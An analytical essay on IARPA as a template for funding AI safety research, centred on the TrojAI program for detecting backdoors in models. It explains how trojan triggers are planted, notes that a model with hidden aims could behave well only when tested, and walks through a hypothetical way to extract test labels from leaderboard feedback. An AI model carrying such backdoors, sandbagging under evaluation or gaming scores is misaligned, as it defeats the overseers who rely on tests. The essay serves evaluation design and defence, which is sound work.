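# IARPA as a template for government-funded AI assurance and safety research

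## What IARPA does and what AI safety funding has to buy

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees and coordinates those agencies. It dates from 2007, when intelligence officials wanted their own equivalent of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). IARPA has no laboratories. According to its *About Us* page, it also has no operational mission, and it passes research results to its customers, the intelligence agencies, which put them to use. By its own count, IARPA has started about 90 programs, on subjects including quantum computing, face recognition and the forecasting of political events.

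Governments that want to fund AI safety research need to know whether it is working, but the researchers have every reason to report that it is. IARPA has faced the same problem from the beginning. It sets a numerical goal in advance, funds competing teams, and pays someone else to score them. Whether AI safety could use this method depends on how the agency operates and what safety research is supposed to deliver.

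### A modified DARPA

*The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Windham and Van Atta) credits DARPA with a part in the internet, GPS receivers and voice recognition software. Other parts of the US government have copied the organisational structure behind that record. DARPA gives unusual power to individual program managers, who are scientists and engineers on fixed terms. A manager chooses a hard problem, funds several teams to work on it and stops paying those that fall behind.

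In *IARPA*, a chapter on the agency as a modified DARPA, Bonvillian (2019) found most of this intact. IARPA's first director, Lisa Porter, was a former DARPA program manager who set out to reproduce DARPA's strengths. Proposed programs must pass the "Heilmeier Catechism", a list of questions DARPA also uses, such as what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, and what tests would show success. Program managers, rather than peer-review panels, lead the choice of teams. Programs also end, and ODNI's *IARPA* emphasizes that the agency does not turn them into permanent institutions.

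IARPA is much smaller than DARPA, with about 25 program managers to DARPA's hundred or so when Bonvillian wrote, and it relies more on competition. Many of its programs are tournaments, in which several teams pursue the same goal in parallel and IARPA scores them all on the same metrics. Bonvillian sees the tournaments and the heavy testing they require as a real departure from DARPA's practice.

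DARPA and IARPA also have different customers. DARPA can launch a technology through private industry, and the Defense Department has a large base of contractors and laboratories to develop it further. IARPA often works on problems with few commercial buyers, such as superconducting computers or speech recognition in languages that companies neglect, so it develops technology directly for intelligence agencies. To keep those agencies interested, it involves them when a manager first pitches a program and again when it reviews proposals and progress. Most of the research is unclassified, open to foreign researchers and free of publication limits. Secrecy mostly begins when the agencies use the results. But program managers need a high-level security clearance before they start work, and getting one takes months and sometimes more than a year, which is a long time to leave a post empty in a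 field that changes as quickly as AI.

Much of Bonvillian's description relies on a July 2017 communication from Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, so it is partly the agency's own account. A public briefing from the same year (IARPA, 2017) matches it on measurable goals, independent testing and the involvement of intelligence agencies "from start to finish", but that briefing also comes from the agency. The description is also becoming dated, since IARPA launched five AI programs in April 2026 using faster prototype agreements (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*).

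### One program from start to finish

Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) was a competition in forecasting world events, and enough of it is public to follow the whole cycle.

The agency starts a program only when it has a good idea and an exceptional program manager to lead it, according to IARPA's *Organization*. The manager's duties include setting the goals and developing the test criteria (IARPA, *Our Program Managers*). Matheny managed ACE before he became IARPA's director. Intelligence analysts often have to forecast events from thin data, and they mostly do it alone or in small groups. ACE would gather judgments from many people and look for better ways to combine them. Matheny presented the plan to prospective bidders on 19 May 2010, and in his slides, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, he asked them for questions and feedback as a "chance to alter the course of events"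 (Matheny, 2010).

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010) gives 30 June as the date of the public call and 18 August as the deadline for proposals. The call included a section on milestones and metrics, so bidders could see how IARPA meant to judge them before they applied. The target was to improve on the best existing forecasts by more than 50 percent.

IARPA pays teams, called "performers", to do a program's research. It lists five main performers for ACE: George Mason University, the University of California, Berkeley, and three research contractors. The competition began in 2011 and ran for four years. According to FCW's *IARPA unveils work on predictive intelligence* (2014), the five teams collected predictions from 15,000 analysts around the world. Participants repeatedly estimated how likely an event was as time passed, and each team combined its participants'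 estimates into a single probability. IARPA compared the forecasts with what happened.

A program's manager talks to each team every two weeks, reads its written report every month and meets with it in person every quarter. In a harder review every six months, IARPA's senior staff, outside technical reviewers and the agencies that might use the results consider whether each team, and the program as a whole, should keep its funding. Bonvillian reports that IARPA typically drops at least one team per phase. Matheny estimated in Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* that about 20 percent of programs and as many as half of the research efforts end without reaching a solution. This readiness to stop is useful for a funder of speculative work, provided that the score actually distinguishes good work from bad.

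ACE's forecasts were easy to score because once the date on a question had passed, the event had either happened or it hadn't. No performer could get the answers early. In most programs, someone has to build the test, and IARPA gives that job to a test and evaluation team separate from the performers. For TrojAI, a later program on hidden backdoors in AI models, IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four testing partners, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and none of the four is also a main performer.

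Matheny said in 2017 that test and evaluation took a fourth of IARPA's budget, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). He told Trajectory Magazine that it came to around $2.5 million a year in a typical unclassified program, which would put the whole program at roughly $10 million a year. IARPA's total budget is secret. ODNI discloses only a total for the National Intelligence Program, which was $78.1 billion in fiscal year 2026 according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, and IARPA's share can't be determined from it.

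Team Good Judgment, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, was the clear winner of ACE. It beat benchmark forecasting methods by more than 50 percent, according to IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day*, a briefing for a later forecasting program. IARPA had a reason to advertise that figure to new bidders, but in 2017 it also released ACE's results and forecasting data, which outsiders can use to check it.

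The last step is transition, in which IARPA hands a result to an agency that will use it, and the public record has less detail about this step. Intelligence agencies had their own prediction market, in which analysts could bet on events, and IARPA has given two versions of its origin. According to its short account, the market grew out of ACE, but according to its longer history, the market came first and ACE developed alongside it. Neither version includes any measure of whether the agencies' own forecasts improved. The publicly visible results are a forecasting company, a popular book by Tetlock and some further IARPA programs.

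### Assurance and the wider field of safety

AI assurance is evidence that an AI system will behave as required in a stated use. AI safety research is broader and aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. A customer who wants assurance has to specify the requirement, but nobody can yet write a testable requirement for some of the concerns in safety research.

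A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in an AI model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's example is a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an attacker has trained to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The model answers correctly when the patch is absent. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), one of TrojAI's testing partners, a backdoor can come in with a purchased model or with outside training data. Organisations buy trained models because training the best ones is so expensive, and even those that train their own usually take some of the data from elsewhere. Finding a backdoor may be very hard, but it is easier to test people who claim they can, because an evaluator can plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean and record which are which.

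When testers need to show that a failure is rare, the requirement is clear, but it is difficult to get enough evidence of the right kind. Suppose a customer will accept a model only if it fails less than once in a million uses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, so a run with no failures supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, three thousand trials without a failure rule out a rate above one in a thousand, and meeting the customer's requirement would take about three million. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. That assumption fails if an attacker searches for the one input in a billion that causes trouble, or if a user applies the model to something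 new.

A model might have aims that its makers did not intend and that it would act on if it had the chance. Good behaviour in a test doesn't rule this out, because a model with such aims could recognise the test and behave well. Evaluators also have no answer key, since nobody knows whether an ordinary model has hidden aims. Researchers can train a model to have one and then see whether others can discover it, which makes the problem much more like the hunt for a planted backdoor. But it is an open question whether an installed aim resembles one that arose by accident. For this problem, a funder would mostly be paying for people to work out what would count as evidence of hidden aims, and only later for the evidence itself.

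### Why public money

Developers have commercial reasons to do some of this work themselves, since a company loses customers if its model gives dangerous advice or falls to a simple attack. The case for public funding is that they will do too little of the work that helps everyone. Suppose a better backdoor detector costs *c* to develop and is worth *b* to each of ten companies. Any one of them will pay for it alone only if *b* is greater than *c*, but the ten together gain whenever 10*b* is greater than *c*. A company that does pay can publish the detector, which lets its rivals benefit for free, or keep it private, in which case they must pay again or go without.

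Babel, a speech recognition program that IARPA launched in 2011, offers some support for this argument. It worked on languages such as Pashto, Tamil and Igbo, in which companies had shown little interest. IARPA regards the datasets as the program's primary impact, along with Kaldi, a widely used open-source toolkit. Government partners kept requesting the data after the program had closed and the technology had advanced. Babel also shows that an intelligence agency can pay for research that outsiders get to use.

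Another argument for public funding is that it can pay people other than the developer to design and run the tests. A hospital or regulator that has only a developer's own test results is relying on a party that has money at stake and that decided which tests to run and which to publish. An outside team still needs access to the model, and a government in a hurry to adopt AI has interests of its own. The idea has some support in Congress. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) listed opportunities for testing AI models before deployment among the provisions of that year's intelligence authorization bill.

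The best-credentialed estimate of the shortfall dates from September 2019, when Matheny, who had left IARPA to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, told a conference panel that less than one percent of AI research and development funding was going to AI security. C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019) reported the figure without any supporting calculation. By security, he meant protection against inputs that trick a model into a wrong answer, trojans, and the reconstruction of training data from the model itself. The estimate therefore excluded accidental failures and unintended aims, and AI budgets have changed too much since then for the percentage to be used today. His argument for spending early is less dated. He said that engineers were still retrofitting security to computer systems whose weaknesses went back to the 1980s, and that AI could need the same retrofitting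 at a cost of billions.

A government that copied IARPA for AI safety research would take on its measurable problems, independent evaluation and classified customers together. Results in the ACE forecasting program were unusually easy to measure because forecasts could be checked against events. A program on backdoors has to plant them in models to create tests with known answers, and a program on a model's own aims may have no way to create such tests. Independent evaluation looks the easiest feature to copy, if the evaluators can get access to the models that matter. The customers are a difficulty because intelligence agencies have good reason to want AI they can rely on, but equally good reason to keep quiet about where theirs fails. Those failures are often what other users of similar models would most like to know about.

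## Turning a safety worry into a scored problem

TrojAI addressed the worry that someone might have sabotaged an AI model before its user received it. That worry was too vague to run a contest on, because it didn't specify what the saboteur had changed, what the defender could examine, or what counted as finding the damage. IARPA settled these points in 2019. Each decision made the problem easier to score but excluded some kinds of sabotage.

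### Choosing which sabotage to look for

The U.S. Army Research Office wrote the *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) with IARPA to invite proposals. It uses a self-driving car as its example. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labelled as speed limit signs, and the car will then run through any stop sign with a sticky note on it.

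IARPA considered it impractical to defend against trojans by guarding or cleaning the training data, because developers now train on enormous public datasets that nobody can monitor. Many developers also start from a model that someone else has published, and a trojan in that model can survive retraining. IARPA therefore assumed that the user already has a finished model, knows little about how it was made, and wants to know whether it is safe to deploy.

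A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and what the defender has to work with. In TrojAI, the defender has the model's code, its structure and its weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The defender may also have a few examples of normal inputs, but has no training data, no training logs and no input known to contain the trigger.

This ruled out methods that look for poisoned examples in the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), defends the choice on the ground that buyers often can't see that data. But a company that trains its own model has the data, and its best defence might be a method that TrojAI could not score.

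The threat model also leaves out customers who use a model only through its maker's servers, since they never receive the weights. This omission mattered more as the program went on. The program could not start work on large language models, the kind behind chatbots, until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. Reese and colleagues left these backdoors out because most models use well-known published architectures, so a buyer can compare a model's architecture with the published version and ask the seller to explain any difference. The argument is reasonable as long as somebody makes the comparison. A detector could score perfectly in TrojAI and still miss a backdoor hidden in a model's architecture.

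The call for proposals also barred performers from trying every possible trigger by brute force, comparing the model with a copy known to be clean, or relying on knowledge of how the attacker had inserted the trojan. They could use human judgment while developing a detector, but the finished software had to run without any. This made the scores comparable. It also ruled out having software pick out suspicious models for an expert to investigate, which is what a careful buyer would probably do.

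### Building models with known answers

The test and evaluation team created an answer key by training the models itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the first round, and *image-classification-jun2020* describes the data. Performers received 1,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and were told which half. Each model sorted invented traffic signs, pasted onto photographs of roads, into five classes with more than 99 percent accuracy. The trigger was a single-coloured polygon on the face of the sign. NIST tested the detectors on another 100 models that the performers never saw.

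NIST also designed the round to test what makes trojans hard to find. It varied the network architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of training images that carried it. Testers have to guess in advance which factors will matter, and these were sensible guesses, but none of the three had a clear relationship with the detectors' scores.

Even if only half the models have planted trojans, the other half can still have faults. A badly trained network may consistently mistake one class for another. Even a good network can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to exploit mistakes the model learned by accident. A patch that reliably makes a model misread a sign could be either a planted trigger or an adversarial example, and a detector may not distinguish between them.

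The evaluators tried to keep these cases apart by training every model to high accuracy and making it as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. Even so, Reese and colleagues say false positives were a major issue throughout the program. The precautions made the answer key more reliable, but they also made the test models more accurate and robust than many models on the market. When a detector flagged an untrojaned model that an attacker could easily exploit, the evaluators scored this as a mistake, although a buyer would have wanted the warning.

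### A probability and a pass mark

The software had to return the probability that each model contained a trojan. It did not have to identify the trigger or predict what the trigger would do. According to the call for proposals, detectors might also be scored on naming the affected classes if detection went well. Detectors had 24 hours to process the whole test set, or about 15 minutes per model in the first round.

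The score was cross-entropy. Let *y* be 1 if the model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and let *p* be the probability of a trojan that the detector reports. The score for that model is

−(*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for any given model, so the score is just −ln of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. The detector's overall score is the average across all the models, and lower is better. A correct answer given with certainty scores 0. A wrong answer costs 2.30 at 90 percent confidence and 4.61 at 99 percent, and at 100 percent the cost is infinite.

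A detector that always reports 0.5, which amounts to random guessing, scores ln 2, or about 0.693. The U.S. Army Research Office's goal for each stage was to "close half the distance between random guessing and perfect performance". Half of 0.693 is 0.3465, which NIST used as the pass mark in the first round. Once the performers reached it, they would all move on to a harder stage together. They were not formally competitors. Under the call, they were to share their work and meet weekly, though a public leaderboard ranked their submissions.

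The rule of half the distance could set targets for stages in which trojans were rare. If 2 percent of models are trojaned, a detector that always reports 0.02 scores 0.098, so the target is 0.049. The rule was convenient before anyone knew what was achievable, but it was not based on how accurate a detector needs to be before people can rely on it. A detector with the same confidence in every verdict reaches the pass mark of 0.3465 by being right about 89 percent of the time, but only if its stated confidence is also about 89 percent.

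### How clipping turns a fail into a pass

Suppose a detector examines 50 clean and 50 trojaned models and gets 90 of the 100 right, with five errors in each group. It is 99 percent confident in every verdict. Its cross-entropy is

0.9 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.009 + 0.461 = 0.47,

so it fails. Almost all of the score comes from the ten mistakes. Now its developers add a line of code that limits every probability to between 0.1 and 0.9. This is called clipping. The verdicts are the same, but the cross-entropy becomes

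0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33,

and the detector passes. At 99 percent confidence it would have had to cut its errors from ten to seven to get the same result.

Reese and colleagues report that the performers quickly learned to clip their detectors' probabilities. The early detectors were fairly accurate but poorly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities didn't match how often they were right. Teams spent significant time adjusting the probabilities to improve their scores. The program eventually changed its main metric to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

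ROC-AUC is the share of all pairs of one trojaned and one clean model in which the detector gives the trojaned model the higher probability, with ties counted as half. The example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The detector ranks 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them correctly and ties on 450, so its ROC-AUC is (2,025 + 225)/2,500 = 0.90. Clipping does not change the ranking, so the ROC-AUC is 0.90 with or without it.

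| Confidence in each verdict | Correct verdicts | Cross-entropy | Brier score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 of 100 | 0.47 (fail) | 0.098 | 0.90 |
| 90%, after clipping | 90 of 100 | 0.33 (pass) | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 50%, pure guessing | none given | 0.69 (fail) | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Results from the first round show how sensitive cross-entropy could be. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five submissions that had already passed and that NIST then tested on another withheld set. Three passed again and two failed. One that passed had a cross-entropy of 0.281 and one that failed had 0.399, though their ranking ability was similar, with ROC-AUCs of 0.92 and 0.895. NIST gave a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.12 for each cross-entropy score. If that is a margin on either side, both ranges include the pass mark, and a different sample of models could have reversed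 the results.

Clipping also corrected the detector's confidence in the example, lowering it from 99 percent to 90 percent, which is how often the detector was right. A buyer may need that accuracy. Suppose that deploying a trojaned model would be 50 times as bad as throwing away a clean one. The buyer should then reject any model with more than about a 2 percent chance of being trojaned. When the unclipped detector labels a model clean, it reports a 1 percent chance of a trojan, so the buyer deploys the model. The clipped detector reports 10 percent, which is correct for this test, so the buyer rejects it. The buyer would end up rejecting every model, and would learn that the detector isn't good enough for the job. ROC-AUC is 0.90 in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

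But calibration on a test where half the models are trojaned doesn't carry over to a market where few are. If 20 models out of 1,000 are trojaned, the detector, with the same error rates, will catch 18 of them and also flag 98 clean models. Only about 16 percent of the models it flags will be trojaned, not the 90 percent it reports. The call for proposals had suggested stages with 2 percent trojaned models, but roughly half of the models that the evaluators built over the whole program were trojaned. Much of the teams' calibration effort therefore went into matching an artificial mix. ROC-AUC, by contrast, doesn't depend on how common trojans are, apart from sampling error.

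The change of metric was probably right for comparing research methods, but a buyer still needs a probability or a cut-off, which ROC-AUC doesn't supply. The Brier score, one of the leaderboard's new metrics when Kulp-McDowall announced the third round, was an available compromise. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, so it rewards calibration but limits the penalty for a confident mistake to 1. In the example, clipping lowers the Brier score only from 0.098 to 0.090. Guessing scores 0.25, so a pass mark halfway between guessing and a perfect score of 0 would have been 0.125, and the detector would have passed with or without clipping.

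### Scoring a repair

Toward the end of the program, IARPA also asked performers to remove trojans. Throwing away a large model because it might contain a trojan is expensive, and a user might prefer a repaired model to none. But a repair that removes the trojan may also damage the model's ordinary abilities, so the score had to cover both trojan removal and those abilities.

The program called its score Fidelity. Let *A* be the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works, and let *C* be the model's accuracy on normal inputs. Then

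Fidelity = ((*A*<sub>before</sub> − *A*<sub>after</sub>) / *A*<sub>before</sub>) × (*C*<sub>after</sub> / *C*<sub>before</sub>).

The score is the fraction of attack success that the repair removed multiplied by the fraction of accuracy that it kept. A repair that removes 80 percent of attack success and keeps 90 percent of accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the same as one that removes 90 percent and keeps 80 percent.

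Users would rarely be indifferent between the two. Suppose that before the repair the trojan always worked and the model was otherwise always right. After the repair, the more accurate model is wrong on 10 percent of normal inputs, and the trigger still works 20 percent of the time. The more secure model is wrong on 20 percent of normal inputs, and the trigger works 10 percent of the time. If one input in a thousand carries the trigger, then over a thousand uses the more secure model prevents an average of 0.1 successful attacks and makes about 100 more ordinary mistakes. It is the better choice only if a successful attack is worse than about a thousand ordinary mistakes. That is quite plausible for a model that screens network traffic for intruders, but hard to imagine for software that sorts holiday photographs. Even so, staff might soon stop using a network screen that was wrong a fifth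 of the time.

Neither model is safe against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 89 percent against the more accurate model and 65 percent against the more secure one. A user facing such an attacker should probably reject both.

For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 25 percent by guessing. In the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, one team's repaired models averaged 0.251 on the exam, no better than guessing, yet the team's Fidelity was 0.298, and the highest on the board was 0.520. Measured against the 0.59 average of the models in another entry, a model that only guesses would still get credit for keeping more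 than 40 percent of its ability. Subtracting the score for guessing before taking the ratio would fix this.

Fidelity is also undefined for a clean model, because there is no attack success to divide by. Yet a user who can't tell whether a model is trojaned may try to repair a clean one and damage it. The leaderboard listed performance on clean models separately, but the headline number didn't include this damage.

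### What a problem needs before anyone can score it

TrojAI could produce scores because its evaluators knew which models were poisoned. In the first round, however, a software bug led NIST to label six models as poisoned when they contained no trigger, four in the training set and two among the 100 test models. If a detector had judged all 100 test models correctly with 99 percent confidence, the two bad labels would have raised its cross-entropy from 0.01 to 0.10, more than a quarter of the way to the limit for passing. NIST could find and publish the mistake because it had built the models and could check how they were made. Evaluators who have to infer the right answers from a model's behaviour may never discover that their labels are wrong.

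A scored problem also needs many cases that differ in the right ways. The evaluators made 19,264 models for 27 datasets, and had another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to use. Without enough variety, a detector can rely on quirks in how the test was built. In one language-model round, the evaluators had used the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" as a trigger. When a detector gave a model the word "mercury", the model tended to complete the phrase because it had learned the sequence in training. The detector could find the trojan from this side effect of how the evaluators had planted it, which a more careful attacker might avoid.

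The program had fewer examples of the kinds of models closest to those people now worry about. Its three language-model datasets contained 194 models, about 1 percent of the program's total, although they took up a quarter of the storage. One had only 12 test models, and a detector that judged all 12 correctly could still have an error rate as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, rightly warns that the scores apply only to the dataset in question and don't indicate how good a detector is in general. But a customer usually wants to know about a model that isn't in the dataset.

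The threat also has to stay the same long enough for someone to build a test around it. TrojAI partly dealt with this by running in rounds, which let it move from images to text, malware detection and language models as the field changed. Reese and colleagues admit that the threats grew to include some they hadn't imagined, such as triggers that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. New rounds help less against an attacker who reacts to the detectors. In its call for proposals, IARPA asked performers to publish their code for anyone to use. This helps defenders, but it also lets an attacker test a trojan against the detectors before releasing it. Performers were not allowed to develop attacks that evade detection, and evaluators could use such attacks only if someone else had published them. A good score therefore meant success against attackers who mostly hadn't adapted to the detector.

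The hardest condition to meet is that a better score should mean less harm. Cross-entropy penalizes a missed trojan and a false alarm equally when the detector is equally confident in both, although a missed trojan could send a car through a stop sign and a false alarm might only lead a buyer to reject a usable model. The choice of test cases can also weaken the link between score and harm. One language-model round included only trojans that worked more than 95 percent of the time, so detectors got no credit for finding one that worked one time in five, which would be enough for a patient attacker. A funder can include weaker trojans and give missed ones more weight. But someone has to decide how much worse a missed trojan is than a false alarm, and the metrics section of the call for proposals gave no figure.

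## Independent testing on models the researchers never see

After building the poisoned models, TrojAI's evaluators had to hide them from the performers they were scoring. A performer with a copy of the test models could study them for weeks, work out by hand which ones contained trojans, and submit software that repeated the answers. NIST therefore kept the test models, known as sequestered data, on its own machine, and performers had to send their software there.

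### One submission through NIST's system

A team first registers and names a contact at its institution, because NIST will run outside code on a government computer. It then packs its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the other software it needs. According to NIST's *Submission*, the team uploads the container to Google Drive and shares it with the program's account, which NIST's server checks every few minutes. The server has to fetch the file because NIST's security policy forbids incoming connections to the test machine.

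The team can try the container on a trial server first. According to NIST's *System Architecture*, this server has a small public dataset and a 30-minute limit, and is meant to catch software that runs in the team's laboratory but crashes at NIST.

The official run takes place on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the hardware, with no network connection. NIST's software starts the container once for each sequestered model, and each time the container must output the probability that the model has a trojan. If the container runs out of time, NIST enters 0.5 for every model it didn't reach. Suppose a detector averages a cross-entropy of 0.30 on the models it finishes, which would pass the first round, but doesn't reach a quarter of the models. Each 0.5 entry has a cross-entropy of 0.693, so the detector's score becomes 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.693 ≈ 0.40, and it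 fails.

During the run, NIST suppresses the container's log messages, because a detector could use them to leak details of the hidden models. Afterwards it posts the score on the public leaderboard. It also sends the team a file showing how many trojaned and clean models the detector would have flagged at each of 101 cut-offs between 0 and 1.

NIST could have avoided all this by sending the test models to the performers and asking for their answers. Reese and colleagues rejected such a take-home test because researchers could solve the hard cases themselves, or learn about the trojans by studying how the models responded to particular inputs. But research code often runs only under its author's supervision, so a good idea could fail at NIST because its code was badly packaged.

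The program could have kept the models hidden without banning human help. It could have brought experts and their software to the evaluator's building and given them a day with models they had never seen, though each test would have cost more.

### Training, test and holdout sets

In most rounds, the evaluators divided the models into three sets. They published the training set, with the answers, so that performers could build their detectors. A detector may do well on these models only because it has memorised them, so NIST took the official scores from a separate test set that it kept private.

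Performers could still learn about the test set from their scores. They could submit roughly every 12 hours, and if a team kept every change that raised its score, it would gradually fit its detector to models it had never seen. The holdout set, which NIST also withheld, was there to catch this. During a round, NIST ran only the best detectors on it, so teams had little chance to tune their software to the results.

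A dishonest team could have learned the answers much faster. Suppose it submits a container that uses a formula based on each model's weights, rather than a search for trojans, to assign 100 test models effectively at random to 100 possible probabilities. The file of cut-offs then shows how many trojaned and clean models received each probability. About 37 models will each be the only one with their probability, which reveals their labels. After several more submissions with different formulas, the team could write a container that looks up the right answer for nearly every test model. It would top the leaderboard but do no better than guessing on the holdout set. There is no sign that any TrojAI team tried this, but suppressing the log messages would not have prevented it.

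The sets changed a good deal over the program:

| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |
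| Language model repair, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | none |

The evaluators deliberately shrank the training sets, in some later rounds to one clean model and one poisoned one. A buyer won't have a thousand labelled examples of the kind of model it wants to check, and with fewer examples, performers had to look for more general signs of a trojan.

The missing holdout sets are harder to defend. Five of the 27 datasets had none, including all three for language models, perhaps because these models are expensive to make and store. As a result, the program had no second hidden set for checking its scores on the models that buyers now care about most.

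### Did the detectors over-fit?

NIST first used a holdout set in August 2020, when two of the five containers that had passed the first round's test failed on the new models. NIST concluded that the teams had not "collectively" over-fit the test set, since several had passed again. That was a generous reading, but the two failures don't prove over-fitting either, because NIST had picked these containers for doing well on the test set. Some had probably been lucky and would have done worse on any new set.

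For a fuller analysis in the final report, the evaluators took the image-classification detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020 to February 2021) and ran each round's detectors on the other rounds' models. They wanted to see whether the teams had found general signs of a trojan or only signs that worked in one round.

The detectors mostly worked best on the round they were built for. In Round 2, the teams led by the contractor Perspecta and by the research institute SRI International both did well, but only a little of that performance carried over to Round 3. The change between those rounds was small. According to TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), the new models were identical in design to the old ones except for adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately altered inputs. A buyer could easily find a bigger difference between two suppliers' models.

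Round 3's detectors had similar problems. Those from ARM's team, which included the University of California, San Diego, did well on Round 3 and poorly on the other two rounds. SRI's detectors were slightly worse than ARM's on Round 3 and slightly better on the others. Several of Perspecta's detectors also did well on Round 2, but none did well on Round 4.

By Round 4, Perspecta had detectors that did well on Rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on Round 3, while SRI's did well only on Round 4. Reese and colleagues treat Perspecta's broader results as evidence that the program was succeeding. The results are encouraging, but the team had already worked on Rounds 2 and 3, so the comparison was partly a test of whether its new detectors still handled old problems. A buyer needs a detector that works on future models, and Perspecta's Round 3 detectors had failed that test.

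To check for over-fitting in the narrower sense, the evaluators compared training, test and holdout scores in Round 4 and published graphs for three teams. Perspecta's first submission did badly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, which suggests that the detectors had memorised the training data. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. SRI's last submission also did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. Another SRI team, with researchers at Stony Brook University, made many submissions without coming close to passing, which the evaluators attributed to its method rather than over-fitting.

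If NIST had scored Perspecta's early submissions on the training models, it would have thought the problem nearly solved. The detector's poor performance on new models is the program's best evidence for withholding data, and it didn't depend on anyone cheating. The team may not have known how badly its detector would do on those models until NIST tested it.

Test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores. This suggests that the teams weren't learning the test set through repeated submissions, but the evidence covers only three teams and one round. Each set also had only 288 models, so a detector that is right 90 percent of the time could easily score five percentage points differently on the two sets by chance, which would hide a modest amount of learning. The holdout set did prove useful when the evaluators combined several detectors into one, because the combination improved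 results on the test set but had mixed results on the holdout set.

NIST built the test and holdout sets in the same way, so a detector that relied on an accidental quirk of NIST's method, such as the language models' tendency to complete the evaluators' trigger phrases, would do equally well on both. Even a perfect match between test and holdout scores would not rule this out. To catch such a detector, a funder could have one evaluator build the test set and another build the holdout set without knowing how the first had done it. TrojAI had enough evaluators to try this.

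### The work of building the test

Besides NIST and APL, the evaluators were Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. The final report credits 36 people across the four organisations. Some built datasets for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or for detecting malware. Others studied why detectors failed.

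A round could require hundreds of models and many more that went unused. For one round on Android malware, the evaluators used 360 models and had 5,469 left over. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), which makes the surplus models public, gives trojans that didn't work reliably as one reason for leaving a model out. Where they could, the evaluators trained each model from scratch, because copies of a single model would have had similar weights and a detector could have found the trojan by looking for what had changed. They couldn't afford to train language models from scratch, so they started from published ones and trained them a little further.

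The program replaced Round 2 with Round 3 partly because of concerns about false positives in the Round 2 data. The new test set had 288 models, and NIST raised the time limit from 24 hours to 36. That still left only seven and a half minutes per model, half as long as in the first round.

NIST ran the tests on a single machine, which had six graphics processors at first and later four that were more powerful. The later setup could run three official submissions at once. If each used its full 36 hours, NIST could finish only two a day across all teams. Many would have finished sooner, but a program with dozens of active teams would have needed more hardware or had much longer waits. These limits make IARPA's practice of spending about a quarter of its budget on test and evaluation seem more reasonable.

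### Independent of whom?

The U.S. Army Research Office's call for proposals described the evaluators as "independent". They were independent of the performers, and none of them stood to gain if ARM beat SRI. Some evaluators developed their own methods, including one for turning a recovered trigger into a picture that people could recognise, but they entered it in an outside competition rather than in TrojAI.

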